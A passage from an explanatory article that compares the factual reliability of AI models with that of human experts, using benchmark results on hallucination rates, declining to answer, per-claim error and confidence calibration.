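| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 / 13 / −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% | 54 / 44 / 16 |
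| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 / 42 / 29 |

Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but a larger share of the answers Carbon gave were right. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.2 gave about 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon and 7 more wrong ones, so they tie at a penalty of about 3, where an answer is worth giving if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Argon scores about the same as both at that penalty. At a penalty of 9, Argon comes first, and Fable 5.2 would have scored higher by declining every question. None of the models was told about these penalties before answering, so Fable 5.2 might do better if a user told it to be more careful.

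Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is higher than Opus 5.5's, but its per-claim error is lower, because it knew many more of the answers.

The gap between Fable 5.2 and Carbon comes partly from how often each declines. To answer as few questions as Carbon, Fable 5.2 would have to withhold its answers to another 28% of all questions. If about a quarter of those answers were wrong, twice its average error rate, it would match Carbon with 58% right and 5% wrong. If more of them were wrong, it would beat Carbon on both measures. Carbon could match Fable 5.2's accuracy only if, when made to guess, it got more than half of the questions it failed to answer fully right. The published scores cover only one answering threshold per model, with no risk-coverage curve, so we can't tell from them how either model would do at a different threshold.

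In the December results from Artificial Analysis, Carbon with medium reasoning effort has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%. If its accuracy at that setting is between 48% and 58%, its per-claim error is between 3% and 4%.

Carbon is less cautious than Argon. Its share of right answers was 10 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers about 2.5 percentage points higher, so about four in five of its additional answers were right. Those additional answers raise its overall score as long as a wrong answer loses less than about four times what a right answer gains, even though Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

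### Model size

Among models whose size is known because their developers publish the weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly tended to rise with the number of parameters, but that the hallucination rate had no consistent link to size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had a higher index score than larger versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also scored higher than some models of similar or larger size.

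If size raises accuracy and leaves the hallucination rate unchanged, larger models will be more reliable per claim. Suppose a small model gets 20% of the questions right and a large one gets 60% right, and both have a hallucination rate of 50%, meaning they give a wrong answer to half the questions they don't get right. The small model is wrong on 40% of all questions, which is two thirds of its answers. The large model is wrong on 20% of all questions, which is a quarter of its answers.

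Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. In August 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B first on that measure, with 1%. At that rate, a model that gets only 1% of the questions right is wrong in about half of its answers, while one that gets 50% right is wrong in only 1% of them. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless accuracy is reasonably high.

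### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Earlier research suggested that models declined fewer questions as they advanced. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer, but they gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including on hard questions where human checkers frequently missed the mistakes.

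*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets. Many of its questions have no good answer, because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask about something nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at declining such questions. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science.

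GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fit this trend, since both were highly accurate and rarely declined to answer. Later models did not fit it. In April 2026, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the results from Jackson and colleagues, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon then reached 4% with high reasoning effort, and it was far more accurate than the tiny models that previously had the lowest rates. Capable reasoning models can therefore decline most of the questions they would get wrong, at least when their instructions encourage it.

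These results don't show that reasoning itself has become harmless. Developers changed many things between models, and the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, unlike many of those in AbstentionBench. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% with high reasoning effort and 4% with medium effort, as one would expect if more reasoning made a model more likely to answer. But that is one model, and the extra effort may also have produced more right answers.

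### Limits of these tests

The questions are harder than the ones people usually ask, because Jackson and colleagues selected them for difficulty and version 1.1 then dropped the easiest. This filtering raises error rates. Suppose a model answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If a test writer discards 8,000 of the questions it got right, its error rate on the remaining 2,000 is 25%. Fable 5.2's error rate on everyday factual questions is therefore probably lower than its 13% on this test.

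The test also covers only short answers from memory, while many people use models that can search the web. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, their wording may suit OpenAI's models. Grading can also be strict. In one example from the grading instructions, giving a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" counts as incorrect.

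Leaked questions seem to be a smaller problem. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for an error. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of zero. The lower penalty would also make it worthwhile to give answers that are only 34% likely to be right.

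Artificial Analysis now combines accuracy and hallucination rate differently in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Fable 5.2 and Carbon each earn about 10 of these 15 points, although Fable 5.2 leads by 13 points on the net score. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points, slightly more than GPT-5 would have earned with its 2025 results.

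Jackson and colleagues wanted AA-Omniscience to have questions that only an expert in the field could answer, but they report no human baseline. Fable 5.2's 79% is almost certainly more than any one person would get across the 42 topics, but its 13% error rate can't show whether a lawyer should trust the model more than a colleague on a question of law.

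## Models and human experts on the same questions, with the option to decline

To compare a specialist's reliability with a model's, researchers need to give both the same questions, let both decline, and count correct answers, wrong answers and declined questions separately. The closest examples come from biology, and their results conflict.

### Biologists and GPT-5.4 on LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse released in 2024, tests practical skills in biology research with multiple-choice questions. Anyone who is unsure can decline to answer by choosing "insufficient information". *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) compares human experts' results on four of the test's eight categories with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper is mainly about Librarian, a tool that searches the Europe PMC library of life-science papers and passes relevant sentences to a model.

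Each cell in the table gives coverage, per-claim accuracy and accuracy, in percent.

| Task | Experts | GPT-5.4 from memory | GPT-5.4 with Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in databases | 86.6 / 86.3 / 74.8 | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.5 | 75.8 / 47.7 / 36.2 |
| Molecular cloning | 82.0 / 73.0 / 60.0 | 90.9 / 46.7 / 42.4 | 97.0 / 46.9 / 45.5 |
| Biological sequences | 92.3 / 85.5 / 78.9 | 85.0 / 61.8 / 52.5 | 98.8 / 64.6 / 63.8 |
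| Troubleshooting lab protocols | 91.0 / 87.0 / 79.0 | 93.5 / 74.3 / 69.4 | 99.1 / 73.8 / 73.1 |
| Average | 88.0 / 83.0 / 73.2 | 85.9 / 58.3 / 50.5 | 92.7 / 58.3 / 54.6 |

On average, about 42% of the answers GPT-5.4 gave from memory were wrong, compared with 17% of the experts' answers. GPT-5.4 and the experts declined about equally often, so the experts' lower error rate didn't come from answering fewer questions. The experts also gave more right answers, so they scored higher than GPT-5.4 whatever the penalty for errors.

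Part of the experts' lead probably came from being able to look things up online, while GPT-5.4 had only its memory. Their lead in per-claim accuracy was largest, at 36 percentage points, on questions about the contents of databases, which the experts could open. It was smallest, at 13 points, on protocols, where the task is to work out what went wrong in an experiment.

The question sets also differed. The experts' figures and the baselines come from the full test, while the results with Librarian cover only its public part, about 80% of the questions. Some categories are small. GPT-5.4's percentages for cloning are consistent with a set of 33 questions, of which it answered 30 from memory and got 14 right. With Librarian it answered 32 and got 15 right, so the improvement there may be only one more correct answer.

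With access to papers, GPT-5.4 answered more questions, but its answers were no more reliable. Per 100 questions, it gave about four more right answers and three more wrong ones, and its average per-claim accuracy stayed at 58.3%. By the tie formula, Librarian improved GPT-5.4's score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 points. The older GPT-4o answered fewer questions with access to papers, with coverage falling from 70.2% to 64.8%, and its per-claim accuracy rose from 49.0% to 54.0%. On average, it gave fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones.

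The paper also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which answered 56.7% of the questions and got 59.6% of those right. GPT-5.4 had much higher accuracy, 50.5% compared with 35.1%, but its claims were no more likely to be true. It answered about 29 more questions in every 100 and got about half of the extra ones right.

AI systems can do better on this test than GPT-5.4 does without tools. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that systems have come close to perfect scores or passed human level on parts of LAB-Bench, including cloning. But they repeat an earlier warning about how the human results on cloning came about.

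Their successor test has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer rather than multiple choice. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. The main results compare models with one another, with and without tools. Written answers also give models a new way to hedge. When asked what is wrong with a lab protocol, they tend to suggest several changes, so Laurent and colleagues instruct them to name a single error.

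### Nine biologists and PaperQA2

LitQA2, another category of LAB-Bench, produced the opposite result. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared biologists with PaperQA2, FutureHouse's system for searching scientific papers, on LitQA2's 248 questions. The question writers picked obscure findings that appear in the main text of recent papers but not in the abstract. They also tested draft questions on ChatGPT to make sure models couldn't easily answer them.

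PaperQA2 turns a question into keyword searches, splits the papers it finds into passages and selects the 30 passages closest to the question. A language model summarizes each passage and scores its relevance. The system can then search again or follow citations to other papers. Finally, it writes an answer from the best summaries, and it is instructed to reply "I cannot answer" if they don't contain enough information. Its per-claim accuracy was highest when it used up to 15 summaries, while its accuracy was highest when it used five.

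All nine people had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. Each received two 20-question quizzes and had up to a week for each. They could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions. Skarlinski and colleagues asked them not to use AI but could not enforce this.

PaperQA2 nearly matched the biologists' overall accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its per-claim accuracy was higher (85.2% against 73.8%), and that difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0036). The margins of 10 to 12 points around the human averages are standard deviations among the nine people, so the averages are less uncertain than the margins suggest.

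The payment scheme may explain some of this difference. The biologists earned $3 to $6 for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each right answer that was larger if their overall score was high. A wrong answer cost them no more than declining, so they had a reason to guess. PaperQA2 was instructed to decline when the evidence was thin. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested became much more accurate per claim when errors cost them money, and the biologists might have done the same. To match PaperQA2's accuracy per claim without losing any right answers, they would have had to withhold about half of their wrong ones.

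PaperQA2's reliability was also less stable than its accuracy. The team wrote 101 of the questions after doing most of the engineering, to check that they hadn't just tuned the system to the first 147. Accuracy on the new questions was about the same, which they took as evidence that the system generalized. But per-claim accuracy dropped with all three language models they tried.

| Model inside PaperQA2 | Accuracy, old / new questions | Per-claim accuracy, old / new questions |
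|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% / 54.5% | 93.9% / 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% / 59.4% | 93.2% / 83.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% / 63.7% | 91.3% / 81.8% |

Each model's share of false claims at least doubled, from 6–9% to 17–18%. The figures for the new questions have margins of about 5 to 7 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The lower values are still above the biologists' 73.8%.

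Participants had open access to the internet, and in a third round of quizzes, several scored above 90% on questions for which the earlier average had been 66.3%. Skarlinski and colleagues found that websites had copied the answers from a public code repository, so a Google search now returned them. They excluded the affected human answers. PaperQA2 doesn't use Google, and the leak didn't affect its results.

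### How search changes per-claim error

*EMBL AI Librarian* shows how much search can matter for a single model. It tested GPT-5.4 under three conditions on the 91 LitQA2 questions whose source papers were available in full in Europe PMC, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o graded the answers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of information | Right | Wrong | Declined | Per-claim error |
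|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 | 75 | 0 | 82% |
| Web search | 64 | 20 | 7 | 24% |
| Librarian | 72 | 15 | 4 | 17% |

From memory, GPT-5.4 answered every question and was right 17.6% of the time. With web search, it answered 92.3% of the questions and was right on 76.2% of those. It gave 55 fewer wrong answers with search, mostly because it found the right answers, as it declined only seven questions. With Librarian, it gave even fewer wrong answers, even though it declined less often.

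GPT-5.4 with Librarian answered without being given options, and had higher accuracy and higher per-claim accuracy than the nine biologists. The comparison is loose because the biologists answered questions from the whole set, including those whose source papers Librarian couldn't read in full. The 82% error rate from memory is also far higher than one would expect on ordinary questions, because the question writers chose facts that few sources mention.

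Search helps much less when the evidence is missing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on hard web-research questions, first from memory and then with search over a fixed library of documents. The researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. On average, the models solved 26.1% of the questions from memory and 6.2% with search. All six did worse with search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

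The models often gave up right answers when they found nothing to confirm them, although they could have ignored the useless documents and kept those answers. More than half of their searches started from their own guesses, not from something they had read. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models analyzed used it less than a third of the time. These scores count only right answers, so refusals, not false claims, may have replaced some of the lost right answers.

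### People who gave up on BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that OpenAI had experienced trainers attempt 1,255 of the questions, and that they reached an answer to 29.2% within two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the answer key.

The people gave about 317 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and declined 888 questions. Their accuracy over all the questions was 25%, and their per-claim error was 14%. The true error rate may be lower, because the answer key has mistakes. *Bathys* (2026) lists misspelled answers and questions with more than one valid answer. For example, the key for one question names the actor Rishi Kapoor, although Matthew Modine also fits.

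Models now answer far more of these questions correctly. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported 77.3% accuracy for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and 72.1% for GPT-5.4. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) got 73.6% from a team of agents running on the older GPT-5, which had scored 54.9% alone.

These scores don't show how often the models declined. If GPT-5.4 answered every question, 28% of its answers were wrong, twice the people's rate. For 86.4% of its answers to be correct, as the people's were, it would have had to decline about three fifths of the questions it failed to solve. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that a search agent weaker than GPT-5.4 failed on 63 questions in a variant of BrowseComp and explicitly declined 33 of them, just over half. If GPT-5.4 declined the same share of its failures, about 16% of its answers would be wrong, close to the people's 14%, and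 it would still give nearly three times as many correct answers as they did.

Some of the models' lead comes from memory. The answers to BrowseComp have leaked onto the web, and models have memorized many of the facts in the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore introduced 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model got fewer than 2% right.

The researchers also recruited people who hadn't written any of the questions and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the two tests are about equally hard for people. GPT-5.4, the best model, solved 72.1% of the BrowseComp questions but only 43.2% of the new ones. If it declined just over half of the questions it would otherwise get wrong on the new test too, about 38% of its answers would be wrong.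 To match people's error rate on BrowseComp, it would have to decline nearly nine in ten of those questions.

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on another set of recent questions. Six people each attempted 100 questions with a web browser but no AI, and solved 22% of them within two hours. Claude Opus 4.8 got 46.2% of the questions right with search and 9.0% without it. However, about 12% of the 400 questions checked failed at least one test of the evidence, wording or answer.

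Search agents often fail because they misjudge what they have found. In 58% of the failures that Yoon and colleagues examined on BrowseComp, the search had turned up the right answer, but the system gave a different one.

Their agents can check each other's work, and these checks separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. When both an agent that had worked on the question and a separate reviewer confirmed an answer, it was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% when neither did. A system that released only answers confirmed by both would therefore match the people's per-claim accuracy on BrowseComp, and it would give more right answers than they did if it answered more than 29% of the questions.

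### Chemists and the ChemBench average

ChemBench, which Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, has 2,788 chemistry questions. Nineteen chemists, most of them doctoral students, took a shorter version with 236 questions. According to *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, OpenAI's o1-preview answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as the best chemist. For some questions, the chemists could use web search and chemical drawing software, while the models answered from memory.

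Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that models beat the chemists in every topic area. The margin varied greatly with the type of question. On a sample of questions from the exam on Germany's chemical prohibition rules, GPT-4 got 71% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%. Few chemists need to know those rules by heart, so this result is better evidence of the breadth of the models' knowledge than of how they compare with a specialist in chemical regulation.

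Models did badly on some tasks that depend on a molecule's shape. When asked how many signals a molecule would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a common laboratory measurement, o1-preview was right 22% of the time. The answer depends on the molecule's symmetry, which is easier to see in a drawing. The models received molecules as strings of text, while the chemists saw drawings on a website the team had built to display them (*Behind the ChemBench Paper*).

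ChemBench's headline result is accuracy, which doesn't show whose claims were more reliable. In *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, the University of Jena's account of the study, Körner says the chemists sometimes admitted they couldn't answer a question with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence.

The models' stated confidence was little help in deciding which answers to believe. Mirza and colleagues asked several models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On one set of safety questions, GPT-4 rated its single right answer at 1 and its six wrong answers at 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were somewhat better overall, but on questions about hazard labels they averaged 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones.

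The nineteen chemists also answered questions outside their specialties, which lowers the human average. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a later test, eight chemists each answered the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3% and the best scored 80.0%, but one of the eight scored 94.1% on the questions in his own field.

### What a fairer comparison would need

Researchers often let people give up but don't report how many of the answers people gave were wrong. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a test that combines images with web search, allowed participants with PhD-level expertise to stop after 30 minutes if they couldn't reach a reliable conclusion. It reports their success rate, which doesn't distinguish stopping from answering wrongly. The human results for EvoBrowseComp have only two categories, "solved" and "gave up", so they don't give a per-claim error rate either. Of the tests described here, only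 LAB-Bench, including LitQA2, reports coverage and per-claim accuracy for both people and models.

Even with those figures, differences in incentives can distort the comparison, as LitQA2's payment scheme shows. Models and human experts would need the same penalty for errors and, as far as possible, the same tools. Researchers could also ask both for a best guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues did with models.

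A model could take a medical progress test under the same rules as the students, but some medical exams may now be too easy for this comparison. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 172 rheumatology questions from specialty-training exams, and the model's answers matched the key on 171. Several other models also disagreed with the key on the remaining question, which dates from 2011–2012.

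One error in 172 questions is too few to measure a model's reliability precisely, since the true error rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 3%. A rheumatologist who skipped the questions she was unsure of might also be wrong 1% or 2% of the time, so a much longer or harder exam would be needed to tell whether she or the model makes fewer false claims.

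## Whether people or models know better when they are right

In the 100-question quiz, Paul and Nora knew the same amount, and Nora made fewer false claims only because she judged well which 40 answers to withhold. Likewise, if a person and a model have the same knowledge, the one that better judges its own answers can withhold more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and so have a lower error rate per claim.

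Earlier results allow a rough comparison. The Haifa students who stood to lose ten times as much for an error as they gained for a right answer gave about 81% of the answers they would have got right and about 10% of those they would have got wrong. Under the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini gave about 80% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones. The students were far better at withholding wrong answers, but their questions were general knowledge, while many of GPT-5 mini's were about obscure subjects.

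### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Good calibration doesn't always go with a good ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which the AUROC measures. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with a participant who is 99% confident in every wrong answer. If that participant is 100% confident in every right answer, the AUROC is a perfect 1, and a listener who noticed the pattern could ignore every answer below 100% and never be misled. Someone who gets 70% of answers right and states 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but those percentages don't help in choosing which answers to withhold.

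The Brier score depends on both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- 90% confident and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 90% confident and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The average for these two answers is 0.41. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

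If an answer has probability p of being right and someone states q, the expected score is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part vanishes when q equals p, so the best strategy is to state one's true belief. The second part is small when p is close to 1, which favors people or models that know a lot. A test-taker who gets 95% right and always states 95% scores about 0.05 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. One who gets 70% right and always states 70% scores 0.21, and can do better only by being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. When two test-takers differ in accuracy, it therefore helps to compare each one's Brier score with the score they would get by always stating their own accuracy.

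### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have found that people are generally overconfident, especially on hard questions, but underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff for this "hard-easy effect". The simplest explanation is statistical. Harder questions directly lower accuracy, but confidence falls by less because it is a noisy signal of accuracy.

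The effect can make whoever does worse on a test look worse calibrated. Suppose a person and a model both state 70% confidence when they are right 70% of the time, and for both, confidence changes only half as much as accuracy. On a test where the person gets 50% right, she states 60% and looks overconfident by 10 points. The model gets 90% right, states 80% and looks underconfident by 10 points. On a test that is easy for her and hard for the model, the results would be reversed, even though the relationship between confidence and accuracy is the same for both.

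Models show the hard-easy effect too. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, which were easy for them, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which was compared with the real probability from US life tables. On average, the models put the chance of being within one year at 34% when it was under 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 81% when it was 92%. Models trained to reason step by step estimated their accuracy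 much better. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% against a real 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

People didn't take this test, so it can't show whether their confidence would have followed difficulty more closely. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* suggests it might have, since the confidence of three older models, including GPT-4o, changed less with difficulty than people's does.

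Training can also make models overconfident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in 2022, but that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less accurate. One possible reason is that the systems scoring its replies during this training gave confident ones higher scores.

### Quiz teams against GPT-4

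*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in live matches similar to Quizbowl. A moderator read out clues, and either team could buzz in at any point to answer. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong early one lost 5. On those scores alone, a team would gain on average by answering early if its chance of being right were above one in three. But it also had to weigh the easier clues it would hear by waiting against the risk that its opponents would answer first.

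Experienced quiz writers wrote 243 questions while watching GPT-3.5's guesses. They revised the clues so that the model would stay wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, but most people could answer by the end. Seventeen human teams then played 93 matches, 55 against GPT-4, GPT-4o or the much smaller Mistral-7B and 38 against one another.

The best quarter of the human teams had a peak rate of correct buzzes more than twice the best model's. Most other people knew less than the best models, and the lower three quarters of teams were less accurate than those models for most of a question. But these teams still usually had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. One player said the models knew a lot but were bad at gauging how well they knew it. For example, a question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora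 Neale Hurston".

Sung and colleagues determined when the models buzzed by setting a threshold on the probabilities of the words in each answer. They chose the threshold using records of people playing ordinary quiz questions. As with the filters for TriviaQA, a threshold chosen on one set of questions may fail on another, especially if the second set was written to fool models. The threshold may therefore have caused some of the wrong buzzes.

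A separate survey partly answers this objection. Fifteen players gave a guess after every clue for 35 to 40 questions and said whether they would have buzzed. They were far more likely than the models to buzz when their guess was right, and typically less likely to when it was wrong. Changing a model's buzzing threshold would raise or lower both rates together, so it couldn't have given the model both advantages. This is good evidence that these players were better than the models at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones, although there were only fifteen players.

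Sung and colleagues also introduced a measure called CalScore, which penalizes a model most for confident errors at a stage when people don't yet know the answer. For each question:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here g is 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, c is its confidence, h is the share of correct answers among human buzzes up to that clue, and r rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. A wrong guess with 90% confidence contributes −0.72 when h is 20% and −0.18 when h is 80%.

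CalScore measures knowledge as well as calibration. If h stays the same, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence averages zero, the middle of the scale, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Sung and colleagues calculated CalScores only for models, and GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.59 using stated confidence. Their conclusion that people were better calibrated is based on when people buzzed.

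The hard-easy effect probably made the models look worse, because the writers had made the questions hard for them. It doesn't explain why less accurate players also had a better ratio of right to wrong buzzes. But even in 2025, people did not lead every model. When Sung and colleagues broke the results down by subject, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio than people in every category, while GPT-4 had a worse one. The players also had 5.5 years of quiz experience on average, so they had practiced this skill. All three models are now far out of date.

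### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave chatbots and people recruited online the same five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, identifying quick sketches, answering trivia questions, and answering questions about an unnamed university. In the last three tasks, participants estimated their score both before and after the main round. The table shows the averages for people and some of the chatbots.

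| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
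| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |

People's estimates of their scores became more accurate after the sketches and the university questions, while ChatGPT's became less accurate. Gemini identified about one of the 20 sketches, but its estimate afterwards was 14. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reported that only people seemed able to adjust, but the full results are more mixed. People's estimates did not improve on the trivia questions, where their final estimates were lower than the score they would have got by tossing a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved in both of its tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improved on the trivia.

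A person or model can estimate their total score accurately without knowing which of their answers are right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first estimate of its score on the university questions was off by about one question in 30 on average, but its confidence in each answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52), so withholding its least confident answers would hardly have reduced its error rate.

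Cash and colleagues made 28 comparisons of how well chatbots' and people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Chatbots did better in 10, worse in four and about the same in 14. People did better only when the researchers calculated AUROC for each participant and then averaged the results, not when they pooled everyone's answers. Pooling can put people at a disadvantage if they use the confidence scale differently, so that one person's 70% means the same as another's 90%.

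People and models both judged their own answers much better on some tasks than on others. With the sketches, the pooled AUROC was 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On the trivia questions, it was 0.50 for people and 0.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of these questions asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. People got only 52% of the trivia questions right, hardly better than guessing, so they knew few answers that they could have told apart from their guesses.

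Cash and colleagues compared average people with the best chatbots, and suggest that a comparison with experts may be fairer. An earlier study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, included experts. Both the neuroscientists and the models were more often right when they were more confident.

### One person and 15 models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types. The first type asks where objects end up, such as a marble in a mug that has a hole in the bottom and is turned upside down. The second requires exact arithmetic, and the third asks for a particular word from a well-known book. The fourth asks for facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

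Fifteen models answered all the questions three times, stating a probability for each answer. One volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table includes the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The fourth column is calculated from accuracy, and the fifth shows how far each Brier score is below the value in the fourth.

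| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy | Improvement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% | 0.344 |

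The two best models had slightly lower Brier scores than the human tester, but they also answered more questions correctly. The human's confidence was the most informative in the table relative to accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.6 close behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, and more of its good score came from that accuracy. Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a fixed confidence of 55% on every question.

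The mix of questions made this easier than it would be in most fields, because the arithmetic questions were obviously more answerable than those about a kiosk in Madrid. The human got 88% right on arithmetic, 92% on objects, 56% on words from books and 28% on unknowable facts. Stating those four percentages throughout would give a Brier score of about 0.157, so merely recognizing the type of question could account for about half of the human's improvement. (The four figures average 66%, which doesn't match the reported overall accuracy of 70.5%.)

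A single tester can show that a person with a search engine can match the best of these models on this test, but not how well people usually do. Sung and colleagues found large differences even among experienced quiz players. The 0.002 difference in Brier score between the human and the two leading models is smaller than either model's variation from run to run. The conditions were also unequal, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe internet access for the human but not for the models.

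Models have nevertheless improved quickly on this benchmark. ConfidenceBench's *Confidence Bench*, an earlier, undated leaderboard, put people far ahead of every model tested, though it used a different score. In the 2026 results, the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6. Accuracy rose by only about 9 percentage points, but the improvement over a baseline that always states the model's overall accuracy as its confidence grew from 13% to 22% to 44%.

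### Medical questions without a right answer

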